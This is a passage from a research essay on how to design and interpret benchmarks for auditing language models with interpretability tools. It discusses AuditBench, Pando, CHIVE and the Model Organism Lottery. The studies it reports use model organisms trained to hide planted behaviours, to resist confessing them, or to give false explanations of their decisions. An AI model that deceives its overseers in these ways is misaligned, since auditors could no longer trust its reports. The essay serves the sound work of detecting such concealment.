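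In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction separates the published failures from the successes. If they are right, a benchmark made of labelled concepts will underestimate SAEs. But discovery tasks need strong baselines too, since a language model can also suggest hypotheses just by reading the data.

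### Measuring the room

Before running any interpretability method, a researcher can check whether the task leaves room for one to help. This takes two measurements with the same reader, metric and test items.

The first is the score of the strongest simple baseline, *B*. The candidates should include asking the model directly, giving the reader more examples, training a linear probe where labels exist, and deleting or editing suspicious words. The researcher should tune these as carefully as the interpretability methods and use validation data to choose the best one.

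The second is a perfect-information ceiling, *C*, for which the reader gets what an ideal method of the kind under test would return. In Pando, an ideal attribution method would identify exactly which input fields matter but would not give the thresholds, so giving the reader the complete rule would set a ceiling that no attribution method could reach.

The room is the difference *C* − *B*, which is roughly the largest gap the task can show between an excellent method and one that adds nothing. The table applies this to the tasks above and to CHIVE, where Karvonen and colleagues measured a baseline but no ceiling.

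| Task | Baseline | Ceiling | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent, unfamiliar prompts | 0.999 (linear probe) | At most 1 | At most 0.001 |
| Biographies, weak baseline | 63% (biased classifier) | 93% | 30 points |
| Biographies, same layer as SHIFT | 86.5% (word deletion) | 93% | 6.5 points |
| Biographies, best layer | 93.7% (word deletion) | 93% | None |
| CHIVE, Gemma claims | 0.814 (transcript only) | Unknown | Unknown |

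The biography task seemed to leave plenty of room for methods to improve on the baseline until someone tried a better baseline. Its ceiling is also only an estimate, because it is the score of another trained classifier. On a different language model, a classifier trained on biased data without gendered words scored 92.7%, higher than the 89% scored by the classifier trained on balanced data, which sets the ceiling.

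The room for improvement over the baseline has to be larger than the minimum reliable difference, or even a perfect method could not reliably beat the baseline. Separating several methods from each other requires more room. If the room is 8 points and the minimum reliable difference is 5, the task can distinguish an excellent method from a useless one, but it cannot reliably distinguish either from a method that captures half the available gain.

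When there is enough room between the baseline *B* and the ceiling *C*, a researcher can report the share of it that a method captures, (*M* − *B*) / (*C* − *B*), where *M* is the method's score. With a baseline of 70%, a ceiling of 90% and a method score of 75%, the share is a quarter. This makes results easier to compare across tasks, but the ratio becomes very unstable when the room is small.

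If the reader's score hardly rises when it has the ideal output, either the baseline was already near the maximum or the reader could not use that output. The baseline score shows which is the case. A baseline of 98% means that the task is too easy, while a rise from 60% to only 62% suggests a fault in the reader or the metric.

If the task is too easy, the researcher can keep only the items that the baseline gets wrong, but has to select them using a separate run from the one used for scoring. Some of the baseline's errors are due to chance, so its score on those items would rise if it were run again. A useless method scored on the same items would show a similar rise and appear to beat the baseline.

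## Whether the test models are representative

A task with plenty of room for improvement can still give a misleading result if the test models are unusual. How researchers plant a behaviour in a model organism affects how easily each method can find it. If training leaves an obvious mark in the activations, a weak method may do as well as a strong one, or a method may score best because it happens to be sensitive to that mark. Every method may fail if training leaves hardly any mark.

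How realistic a model organism needs to be depends on its purpose. A comment on the forum post *Three types of model organism* points out that worst-case organisms, which put an upper limit on how hard a problem could be, need not behave realistically. But a benchmark meant to show which method works best on ordinary models needs organisms that resemble those models.

### Traces of narrow training

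Most organisms come from narrow finetuning, which is further training on data about a single topic or behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that it changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each model before and after finetuning. At each of the first five token positions *j*, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

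*δ_j* = average of (*h_j*, finetuned − *h_j*, original)

They then inserted this vector into a prompt that leads the model to name related tokens. They also added it to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. One model had come to prefer cats after training only on number sequences. Its vector produced the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" in the prompt, and adding it to the activations led to a joke about a barista and a physicist that included "a cozy cat coffee".

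An agent running GPT-5 used these outputs to work out what 33 organisms had been trained to do. The chat-only agent received ordinary answers to the same questions instead.

| Agent | Further queries allowed | Found the broad objective | Scored 4 or 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

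The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. A benchmark of narrowly trained models could therefore overstate how well methods that compare two versions of a model would work elsewhere.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. A model trained only on documents about one topic can reduce its errors by representing that topic all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the finetuned model's activation along *δ* with the original model's value. All three models they tested then predicted the finetuning documents less well, but two of them predicted ordinary text better.

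If overfitting causes the traces, adding unrelated text to the training data should weaken them, and it did. One sample of web text for every ten finetuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the drop in readability may reflect a weaker behaviour.

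Training text can also leak into an organism's answers. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, examined 18,584 completions from AuditBench's smaller document-trained models. It found that 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, even though the researchers had removed the system prompt about PRISM-4. In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also stated the hidden behaviour as fact. A commenter reported that a tool that searches for such leaks scores close to the maximum on AuditBench's document-trained models. One of AuditBench's creators replied that its main results came from the larger Llama models, so the 15.2% figure does not apply to them directly.

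### Matching models on behaviour

To separate the effect of the training method from the strength of the behaviour, researchers need organisms that show the same behaviour equally often. AuditBench varies the training method but does not match its models in this way. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did so for three harmless behaviours:

- giving false advice about baking cakes, such as setting the oven to 450°F;
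- favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food;
- mentioning submarines when the subject is military.

Each behaviour was planted in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using seven training methods. Six of these are applied after a model's ordinary training and use example conversations, invented documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The preference pairs are used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

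The seventh method, integrated DPO, repeats the model's original preference training with a small share of the data altered or added, to imitate how an unwanted behaviour might arise during ordinary development. For OLMo, the altered or added pairs made up less than 2.5% of about 378,000. For Gemma, Szablewski and colleagues added a stage of preference training based on OLMo's data.

Seven methods, three behaviours and two base models give 42 organisms. Retraining the OLMo cake-baking models with two other data orders added 14, and retraining five submarine models on regenerated data added five more, for a total of 61.

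Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 distilled variants, called students. Each student learned to imitate a teacher's responses. The teacher was either one of the organisms or a model prompted to show the behaviour. Teacher and student always had different base models, because a student can pick up hidden traits from a teacher that shares its base model.

The behaviour rate is the share of responses to 435 triggering prompts that a language model classifies as containing the planted reaction. The team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the variants of each behaviour had similar behaviour rates. The table shows the OLMo models in the main comparison.

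| Behaviour | Before planting | Integrated DPO | Range across variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4% to 30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2% to 14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9% to 80.5% |

All the variants in the main comparison had rates within 6 percentage points of integrated DPO's, except the two document-trained cake models, which were 6 to 7 points below it. A six-point margin is loose for Italian food, where the variants with the lowest and highest rates exceeded the original model by 6.2 and 11.5 points. The highest had therefore acquired nearly twice as much of the behaviour as the lowest.

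Two further checks tested whether the planted behaviour was too easy to notice. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the organisms showed the planted reaction 0.14% of the time on average and never more than 1%. A language model also read ordinary responses to unrelated prompts and guessed the behaviour. It usually failed, but it did moderately well on OLMo's document-trained submarine models. Szablewski and colleagues excluded these models, their Gemma counterparts and the students of both from the main results.

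### How far the scores spread

The team then tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens (a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers). In the main tests, all four methods used the difference between an organism's activations and those of an earlier version of the model without the behaviour.

The table shows how much the logit-lens results varied on OLMo. Each figure is the average probability that the lens assigned to tokens related to the behaviour, taken from whichever of the last two layers gave the higher value.

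| Training method | Cake baking | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 0.27% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed with other data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.11% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.01% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.01% | excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.02% | excluded |

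The training method that makes a behaviour easiest to read differs for each behaviour. Training on documents works best for cake baking but leaves almost no sign of the preference for Italian food. Many of the smallest figures are probably noise, which Szablewski and colleagues estimated by scoring each organism for behaviours it did not have. They report that only the submarine models rose above this noise at the middle layer, so the table omits that layer. Including it would put integrated DPO first for Italian food, at 2.4%.

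Integrated DPO was more consistent on the other methods. With activation oracles and steering, it had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every behaviour and both base models. If the rankings were random and independent, the activation oracle result would occur about one time in 1,000, so it is unlikely to be luck.

Distillation made the behaviours even harder to read. Oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained organisms, but only 16.3% of the time in their students. For students of DPO-trained teachers, the figure was 5.6%, compared with 10.8% for integrated DPO itself. This may be because students learn from a teacher's ordinary responses and never see the oddly written data the teacher learned from. These students are useful as difficult tests, but they may not be representative, because nobody knows how readable a naturally acquired behaviour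 would be.

SAE scores were nearly tied at the bottom of the scale. On unrelated prompts, only 1 of 12 Gemma variants scored above the noise, but on prompts about military subjects, all five submarine variants did. The unrelated prompts had hidden the signal. Choosing prompts that reveal it requires knowing the subject of the behaviour in advance.

### Other influences on the order

Szablewski and colleagues could not confirm that mixing in unrelated data makes behaviours harder to read. Across eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo, mixing substantially lowered the score in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four.

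The disagreement with Minder and colleagues may come from matching the behaviour rates, which removes any advantage due to a stronger behaviour. Minder and colleagues also used far more training data, with 40,000 documents per organism, while the main document-trained cake models on OLMo were trained on between 960 and 1,440 samples. Minder and colleagues found weaker traces with less finetuning data, so the smaller training runs may have left weaker traces for mixing to remove.

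The submarine models trained on regenerated data were consistently harder to read than the originals, and changing the base model sometimes changed how the training methods ranked. Reordering the training data had little effect, but the team tested this only on cake baking, where scores were generally low and had little room to vary.

Whether scores tie can also depend on access to an earlier version of the model. Oracle scores on the Italian-food variants differed widely with that access but were roughly equal without it. Auditors of real models often have no suitable earlier version to compare against, so a benchmark that supplies one may rank organisms, or methods, by differences that disappear in practice.

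### Damage beyond the planted behaviour

Two organisms can show a behaviour equally often even if one has lost many of its other abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, give the example of two cake-baking models from the Lottery collection, one of which repeated itself in ordinary conversation. They propose three criteria for validating an organism:

- The behaviour should appear with its trigger and stay absent without it.
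- General ability should stay close to the base model's. They measure it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, on which a language model rates conversations.
- The organism's written reasoning and activations should look natural.

The score for the naturalness of the reasoning depends on how often a language model can tell whether the organism or its base model wrote a solution to a mathematics problem. If it is right a fraction *d* of the time, the score is 2(1 − *d*), capped at 1. Guessing gives 1, and 77% accuracy gives 0.46. For activations, the score is the share of tokens from Minder and colleagues' method that are unrelated to the planted behaviour.

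Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to 80 Pando organisms trained to answer yes or no without explanation. They then used DPO to train new versions with the same hidden rules, requiring at least 95% accuracy on the rule. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the base model's.

| Criterion | Released version | Retrained with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 97% | 98% |
| MT-Bench | 86% | 94% |
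| Natural reasoning | 47% | 88% |
| Natural activations | 99% | 99% |

The released models had almost none of the traces that Minder and colleagues describe, but the models' reasoning was easy to distinguish from the base model's. Checking only for those traces would have missed this second artefact.

### Capability and the logit lens

Wang and colleagues next asked whether a method improved most on the organisms that had recovered the most ability. They fitted this regression for each method:

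Δaccuracy = *a*_depth + *b*₁ ΔMMLU + *b*₂ ΔMT-Bench + *b*₃ Δreasoning + *b*₄ Δactivations + error

Here Δ is the change from the released version to the retrained one, and *a*_depth is a separate constant for each depth of the decision rules. For the logit lens, the four changes explained a further 25% of the variance in accuracy beyond depth (ΔR² = 0.25). The coefficients for MMLU and MT-Bench were both positive, at 0.34 in standardised units.

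One of these organisms decides whether to buy a car based mainly on its brand. On six examples where it rejected a BMW, retraining raised the number of times "BMW" appeared among the lens's top ten tokens from 13 to 64. The reader's accuracy with the lens rose from 0.56 to 0.76.

Of the nine procedures tested, including baselines, circuit tracing was the only other one for which the link passed the correction for multiple tests (ΔR² = 0.16), and leaving out a single organism could make that result non-significant. The reader with no tool had a ΔR² of 0.01. This reader is a useful negative control because it sees only ten correct examples of the organism's decisions, so the organism's general ability should not affect it.

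Without the control for rule complexity, higher capability went with higher accuracy among the released organisms, even for the reader without a tool. Wang and colleagues traced this to simple rules, which were easier to guess and did less damage to capability when planted. After they controlled for complexity, the correlations between capability and accuracy disappeared.

Comparing each organism with its retrained version removes the rule's direct effect, but may not remove all of its influence. Organisms with complex rules often needed more aggressive retraining, and at the greatest depth, 13 of 20 organisms needed non-default settings. Rule complexity could therefore still have affected both how much capability recovered and how much the lens improved.

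### What the Lottery correlation can support

Wang and colleagues also retested 19 of the OLMo organisms from the Lottery. After adjusting for the behaviour, MMLU scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.92) with logit-lens scores, but only when the lens was applied to the organism alone, without an earlier version for comparison. MMLU scores had no significant relationship with scores from activation oracles or from the logit lens applied to activation differences.

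Most of the correlation comes from the difference between DPO and the other training methods. A randomly chosen DPO organism ranked above a randomly chosen organism of another type with probability 0.90 on MMLU and 0.96 on the logit lens. The data therefore cannot show whether better-preserved ability made the behaviour readable or whether DPO affected both separately.

The lens scores were also tiny. In the submarine models, the tokens counted as relevant received at most 0.09% of the probability. Szablewski and colleagues had classed such scores at the middle layer as no higher than noise. Some of the counted tokens, such as "rail" and "Buccane", are hardly specific to submarines. If the original model produces them too, an organism that stays close to it will score well whether or not the lens has detected the planted behaviour. Scoring the original model the same way would test this.

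Results on a new set of organisms also call for caution. Wang and colleagues planted three demographic biases in the medical decisions of Llama-3.1-8B and kept 163 organisms that showed them reliably. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in organisms with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, it revealed less in those with better MT-Bench scores (−0.40). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these relationships are correlational. The criteria can identify a damaged organism, but they don't predict whether the damage makes a behaviour easier or harder to find.

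These experiments also show a cost of mixing in other data. Adding chat data made the medical organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Their activations were already almost free of traces, so mixing had little to fix. Wang and colleagues instead recommend averaging the organism's weights with those of its base model:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*_base + *q* *W*_organism

In the organism examined in detail, the behaviour was as frequent at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, but medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning were closer to the base model's at 0.8. At 0.6 or below, the behaviour became too rare.

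### Limiting a claim to a training method

Controlled variants matter most when they change how two interpretability methods compare. In this invented example, methods A and B try to identify the same behaviours in two sets of model organisms that show those behaviours at equal rates.

| Organisms | Method A | Method B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on conversations | 60% | 45% | +15 points |
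| Integrated DPO | 30% | 42% | −12 points |
| Average | 45% | 43.5% | +1.5 points |

A benchmark with only the first set would show a win for A, and one that reported only the average would show a tie, but neither would describe the results accurately. If the ranking changes between variants matched on behaviour, any claim about which method is better must specify the training method it applies to, as in "A identifies these behaviours more often in organisms trained on conversations".

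The change in A's advantage has to be larger than the noise. Suppose A's advantage on each set has a standard error of 4 points, calculated with organisms as the unit. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two advantages has a standard error of 4√2, or about 5.7 points. The observed change of 27 points is far too large to be noise, but a change of 10 points could be. If both methods had scored near zero on the integrated organisms, we couldn't rank them on that set, and the claim would still apply only to the organisms trained on conversations.

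A ranking that holds across all the variants supports a wider claim, but only within the range of behaviours and base models tested. The Lottery organisms have about a billion parameters and harmless habits, so even a consistent ranking on them would need retesting on larger models with behaviours such as deception.

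## Whether the methods carry any usable signal

Methods can also tie because they reveal nothing useful about the model. Showing this takes two pieces of evidence. First, another method must beat the baseline on the same benchmark. This positive control shows that the task leaves room for improvement over the baseline and that the reader and the metric can detect a good method. Second, the failing methods' raw output must lack the information the task requires. If the information is there, the reader may have missed it.

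CHIVE had no positive control of this kind, since none of its tools beat the transcript. On AuditBench, scaffolded black-box tools beat the default agent, but they return ordinary text from the model, so their success does not show that the agent can interpret a list of latents.

In the MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, attribution methods were among the best at finding circuits. Supervised methods, which use labelled examples to learn where a model stores a particular variable, were best at locating such variables. SAE latents were no better at locating variables than the individual numbers in an activation. An insensitive metric probably doesn't explain this, since the same test separated other methods. But the supervised methods relied on labels, so their results don't show how well a method without labels could do.

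In Pando, published in April 2026, Zhong and colleagues also examined what the failing methods' output contained.

### How Pando plants its rules

Each of Pando's 720 models makes one kind of yes-or-no decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten named fields, five binary and five numeric. The hidden rule is a decision tree whose depth, from one to four, is the number of fields it uses. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of decision, depth and explanation condition (3 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 720).

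Zhong and colleagues use a rule about oversight, logging and risk as an illustration, written as a depth-3 tree. Their example input describes an unauthorised user with a trust score of 22, a request with a complexity of 85 and an estimated risk of 90, low oversight, and logging switched off. The tree checks oversight and then logging, compares the risk with a threshold of 70, and returns yes.

A model trained to explain its decisions truthfully adds to its yes or no answer that oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70. A model trained to explain them falsely adds that the user is unauthorised, complexity is above 80 and trust is below 50. The false explanation describes the input accurately, but none of the fields it cites affects the decision. Models in the third condition answer only yes or no.

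The illustration is simpler than the real trees. If only that one path led to yes, the model would output yes for about 7% of inputs, whereas Zhong and colleagues required between 40% and 60%. A real depth-3 tree has eight paths, about four of which lead to yes, and the risk threshold can differ between branches.

A method's failure on Pando is unlikely to mean that the model didn't learn its rule. Each model trained on 100,000 examples worded in about 1,000 different ways, and Zhong and colleagues kept only the models that followed their rule on more than 95% of new inputs.

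Every method uses the same ten labelled examples and the same two-stage reader, so only the method's output changes. For plain gradients, this output starts from the difference between the model's scores for the two answers:

Δ = score(yes) − score(no)

A token's importance is the length of the gradient of Δ with respect to that token's embedding. A field's importance is the sum of its tokens' importances. Relevance patching (RelP) calculates similar scores but, like layer-wise relevance propagation, changes the rules for passing values back through some of the network's layers.

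### Accuracy and field recovery

The table gives average scores in percent. The last column gives the field metric, calculated as F1, for models without explanations.

| Information added to the ten examples | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, truthful | Accuracy, false | Field F1, no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
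| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Nothing (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |

(Token similarity lists the words whose embeddings most resemble an activation. Circuit tracing maps which internal features influence one another on the way to the answer.)

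Without explanations, RelP beat the baseline by 4.7 points, but the four methods that do not report gradients directly were all within two points of the baseline. False explanations misled the reader that relied on them but not the one using RelP.

RelP's lead in accuracy is real but modest. On the car decision, Zhong and colleagues trained further models with two other input formats. RelP beat the baseline in all nine combinations of format and explanation condition, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. They also tested a program that generates 200,000 decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and combines the predictions of the rest by vote. It had no access to the models' internals but scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, almost level with RelP in the second case. Unlike an ordinary black-box baseline, the program was designed with the knowledge that the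 rule is a small tree. Still, its results show that better reasoning about the ten examples can produce much of the same gain.

The positive control is stronger on field F1, where RelP leads the baseline by 16.8 points and the tree-voting program by 10.4.

### Ceiling, floor and a metric closer to the signal

Scores averaged over all depths hide a ceiling effect at depth 1 and a floor effect at depth 4. A tree of depth *d* has 2^*d* paths, and if they are equally common, ten random examples miss 2^*d* × (1 − 1/2^*d*)^10 of them on average. The table compares this number with the scores of RelP and the baseline on models without explanations.

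| Depth | Paths | Paths missed by ten examples | Accuracy, RelP / baseline | Field F1, RelP / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0 | 96.6 / 94.4 | 98.6 / 92.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 90.4 / 83.9 | 90.2 / 75.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.1 | 70.9 / 64.5 | 67.9 / 44.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.4 | 60.8 / 57.2 | 56.7 / 34.0 |

At depth 1, the ten examples nearly determine the rule, so a method can add little. At depth 4, the examples miss about half of the paths. Even a reader who knew every field and threshold would have to guess on the missing paths, which would limit accuracy to about 74%. Actual scores are much lower because the reader also has to work out the thresholds. Copying the answer of the most similar example scored 59.0% at this depth, more than every interpretability method except RelP.

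A benchmark that used only depth-4 trees and reported only accuracy would therefore show the methods nearly tied, even though RelP leads by 22.7 points on field F1 at that depth. F1 directly measures what an attribution method reports, while accuracy also depends on the thresholds and on the answers for paths that the examples miss. These later steps reduce the difference between methods and add noise.

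The published intervals allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of metric matters. If the scores are treated as independent, RelP's lead is about 2.5 standard errors on accuracy and 5.8 on F1, while the lead for plain gradients is about 1.5 and 4.0. Accuracy alone would therefore leave it unclear whether plain gradients help at all. Because all the methods ran on the same models, a paired comparison would be more precise, and it could use the individual predictions that Zhong and colleagues released.

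A metric that scores whether a method finds the right fields is closer to the signal, but it is less useful to an auditor than one that scores predictions of what the model will do. Reporting both metrics shows whether a method failed to find the evidence or the reader failed to turn it into predictions. On Pando, the SAE, logit lens and circuit tracing scored near the baseline on both.

These ties don't prove that the effect is zero. The SAE's lead on F1 is 1.6 points, with an approximate 90% interval from −4 to +7. This rules out a gain as large as RelP's but not a gain of 5 points.

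### What the failing methods return

One of the depth-1 models outputs yes exactly when a car is used. For a used white BMW from 2016, RelP correctly gives condition the highest importance (7.85), but price is close behind (6.82), followed by year (4.80).

The logit lens returns "yes" as one of its top tokens from the middle layers onwards. The reader already knows that the model answered "yes", and the output doesn't explain why.

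The SAE output contains about 20 latents for each of 26 layers, selected by their effect on the answer. In the last layer, the latents with the largest effects have descriptions such as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions" and "references to legal or structured standards". Zhong and colleagues also tried keeping only latents whose descriptions contain car-related words. This version includes "describing condition", but also latents for the BMW brand, the model year and safety features. The reader can't tell whether a latent is active because the input mentions a field or because the decision depends on that field.

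One example could be unrepresentative, so Zhong and colleagues checked the output of several methods across 80 car-buying models.

### Splitting the variance

The analysis reduces each method's output to one number per field for each input. For gradients and RelP, the number is the field's importance. For the logit lens, it is the average score of the field's name as a possible next token. For SAEs, it is the total activation of latents whose descriptions mention the field. The main analysis uses the five fields with two possible values.

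These numbers vary for several reasons, and the analysis adds the possible explanations one at a time:

1. Field identity measures how much of the variance comes from some fields always scoring higher than others.
2. Field value measures how much more of it depends on what the field contains, such as BMW instead of Toyota.
3. Decision relevance measures how much more depends on whether the field is part of that model's hidden rule.

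Suppose brand and colour are each part of the rule in half the models. An ideal method scores a field 8 when it is in the rule and 2 when it is not, so decision relevance explains all the variance. A useless method scores brand 8 and colour 2 whatever rule the model follows. Its scores vary just as much, but field identity explains all the variance.

The table gives the share of variance from each source. The three SAE rows use different criteria for selecting latents: activation strength, activation weighted towards rarer latents, and effect on the answer.

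| Method | Field identity | Field value | Decision relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Plain gradients | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| SAE, strongest latents | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| SAE, rarer latents | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SAE, by effect on the answer | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Decision relevance explains more than half of the variance for RelP but at most 2.3% for the SAEs and the logit lens. The order of the steps should matter little because Zhong and colleagues chose each rule's fields at random, which made relevance almost unrelated to identity.

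RelP gives colour an average of 1.8 when it is irrelevant and 10.0 when it is in the rule. With the SAE that favours rarer latents, descriptions mention condition about 110 times per input when it is irrelevant and 123 times when it is in the rule. They never mention colour, so a reader using these counts would pick condition for nearly every model.

The last SAE row fails for another reason. The descriptions of its selected latents hardly ever mention any of the fields, so neither identity nor relevance explains its scores.

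### Why the reader is not the main suspect

This analysis does not use GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1's mistakes cannot explain the results. A further test on all ten fields measures how well a method's score for one field separates the models that use that field from those that don't. The average AUROC is 0.90 for RelP and 0.85 for plain gradients, but between 0.50 and 0.51 for every SAE version.

This test is generous to the methods because it compares the same field across many models, while a reader has to compare different fields in a single model. For example, RelP's score of 6.82 for price is ordinary, since price averages 7.3 when it is irrelevant, but a reader might not know that. The SAE scores are at chance even on this easier test, so a reader who knew what was normal for each field would still learn nothing from them.

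The logit lens also averages 0.50, but its results for individual fields range from 0.22 for colour to 0.65 for horsepower. A value far below 0.5 can be informative to someone who knows to reverse it. The lens may therefore carry a weak signal that does not show in its average, although the reader had no way to know which fields to reverse.

RelP's success also supports the argument, since the same reader, GPT-5.1, made better predictions when its input contained the right information. But RelP returns a short list of named fields, and GPT-5.1 is told in the prompt that higher scores suggest a field is part of the rule. The circuit-tracing output can run to about 200,000 tokens even after filtering and truncation, so RelP's success does not prove that GPT-5.1 could find an equally good clue in a trace of that length.

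Zhong and colleagues did not include circuit tracing or token similarity in the variance analysis, so the reader or the presentation remains a plausible cause for those two methods. They list improving how circuit traces are presented to the reader as a future direction. A researcher could test whether the reader or the presentation is the cause by inserting a correct clue into an otherwise uninformative trace and checking whether the reader finds it.

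The SAE result is evidence against the combination of the SAE and its latents' descriptions, and doesn't show that the latents themselves contain nothing. The analysis matches words in the descriptions, so a latent that responds to the decisive field but is poorly described adds nothing to the score. To test the latents alone, a researcher could train a classifier on their activations to predict which fields are in each model's rule.

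Choosing which part of a tool's output to examine can create a similar problem. *NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* applies natural-language autoencoders to AuditBench's models, but describing every token was not feasible, so it samples tokens by how well the autoencoder reconstructs them. If the sampled tokens contain no evidence, the evidence may be in tokens that were not sampled.

### How far the Pando result reaches

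Zhong and colleagues argue that their setting is simple and favourable, so methods that fail here are unlikely to succeed at real audits. This is persuasive for methods that ought to work on any model, but less so for the SAEs and the circuit tracer, which rely on dictionaries trained on Gemma before the hidden rules existed. Finetuning may have created directions that those dictionaries don't contain. Tuning the tools to each model would have required more resources and could have leaked information, because the extra training text would have shown how the model behaves on further inputs.

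How the models were trained may also matter. When Zhong and colleagues mixed web text into the training data for 60 models with trees of depth 1 to 3, the logit lens scored 82.8% and the baseline 78.4%. This 4.4-point lead is almost as large as RelP's in the main results. It could be noise, since there were so few models, and the lens scored slightly below the baseline when instruction data was mixed in instead. But the lens also improved on Wang, Bau and Wallace's retrained Pando models as their general ability recovered, which is some evidence that the lead is real.

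The positive result for gradients also has limits. Each field in Pando occupies a few identifiable tokens, so summing the token scores gives a natural measure of the field's importance. In a real audit, the cause of a behaviour might be a tone or an implication spread over a whole conversation. Gradient methods also require a specific output to explain. In Pando that output is the choice between yes and no, but an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour may not know which output to examine.

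All the models have two billion parameters, their planted rules use at most four fields, and the reader cannot choose its own examples. Within these limits, Pando gives good evidence that the SAE packages it tested carry little usable information about the rules. It does not show that white-box methods in general lack such information, because RelP is a white-box method.

### Current methods or the whole class

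The same distinction came up in the comments on the forum post about AuditBench by Sheshadri and colleagues. One commenter called the benchmark's results a "meaningful negative update" on using top-down interpretability for auditing. Top-down methods look for high-level concepts in a model without first working out how its small components operate.

The commenter reasoned that white-box tools should have had an advantage, because the models were trained not to confess under black-box questioning. Instead, the training seemed to reduce the performance of white-box and black-box methods about equally, a result the commenter placed in the bottom tenth of what they had expected. They still thought white-box methods would probably help to detect coherent misalignment, meaning a model that consistently pursues the wrong goals, but knew of no strong evidence for this. They also asked why the paper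 did not present the result as a major setback for interpretability.

A second commenter agreed that the result was negative but thought it was mostly evidence against the particular methods tested and against the idea that the field had made much progress. White-box methods are a very broad class, and researchers have explored only a small part of it. The commenter accepted that the result still lowers expectations for new methods, to the extent that earlier work of the same general type has also produced little.

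Neither commenter's name appears in the archived thread, and no reply is identified as the AuditBench team's answer to the question about the paper's framing. One comment relays information from the team on a different question, which was why the default agent succeeded so often. The reasons were that the training against confession worked on many behaviours but failed completely on others, that the agent had ten guesses, and that it is difficult to hide a behaviour from unfamiliar prompts. The uneven training matters to the dispute because no tool can improve much on ordinary chat for behaviours that chat already reveals.

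How much these failures count against white-box methods as a class depends partly on whether the methods share a flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that white-box auditing is promising, meaning each new method has a 20% chance of beating the baseline, and a 50% chance that no method ever will. AuditBench tested five white-box tools. If all five fail independently, the probability that the class is promising falls from 50% to about 25%, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 and 0.33 / 1.33 ≈ 0.25. If they all fail because of one shared flaw, they count as a single failure, and the probability falls only to about 44%. These probabilities are invented, but Pando offers some evidence for a shared flaw. It found that the logit lens and two of the SAE versions mainly reflected which fields were present, not which ones determined the decision.

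The kind of method that won also matters. When ordinary probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent, Marks, a co-author of AuditBench, took this as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general. That inference is reasonable when the winning method does not depend on understanding the model. But Pando's winner reads the model's internal computation, so the result favours one kind of interpretability over another.

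AuditBench alone is weak evidence even against the methods it tested, because several tools returned useful evidence that the agent did not use. Later work supports the second commenter on one point. The rebuilt version of honesty steering succeeded on document-trained models where the original had failed, so the problem was the original tool rather than steering in general.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts a model's original weights from its finetuned weights and keeps only the dominant direction of the change in each matrix. It finds that the planted behaviour is concentrated in these directions. This method uses weights instead of activations, so the failure of SAEs and the logit lens is weak evidence about whether it works. But it requires the original weights, and a behaviour that developed gradually during a model's main training might not be concentrated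 in one direction.

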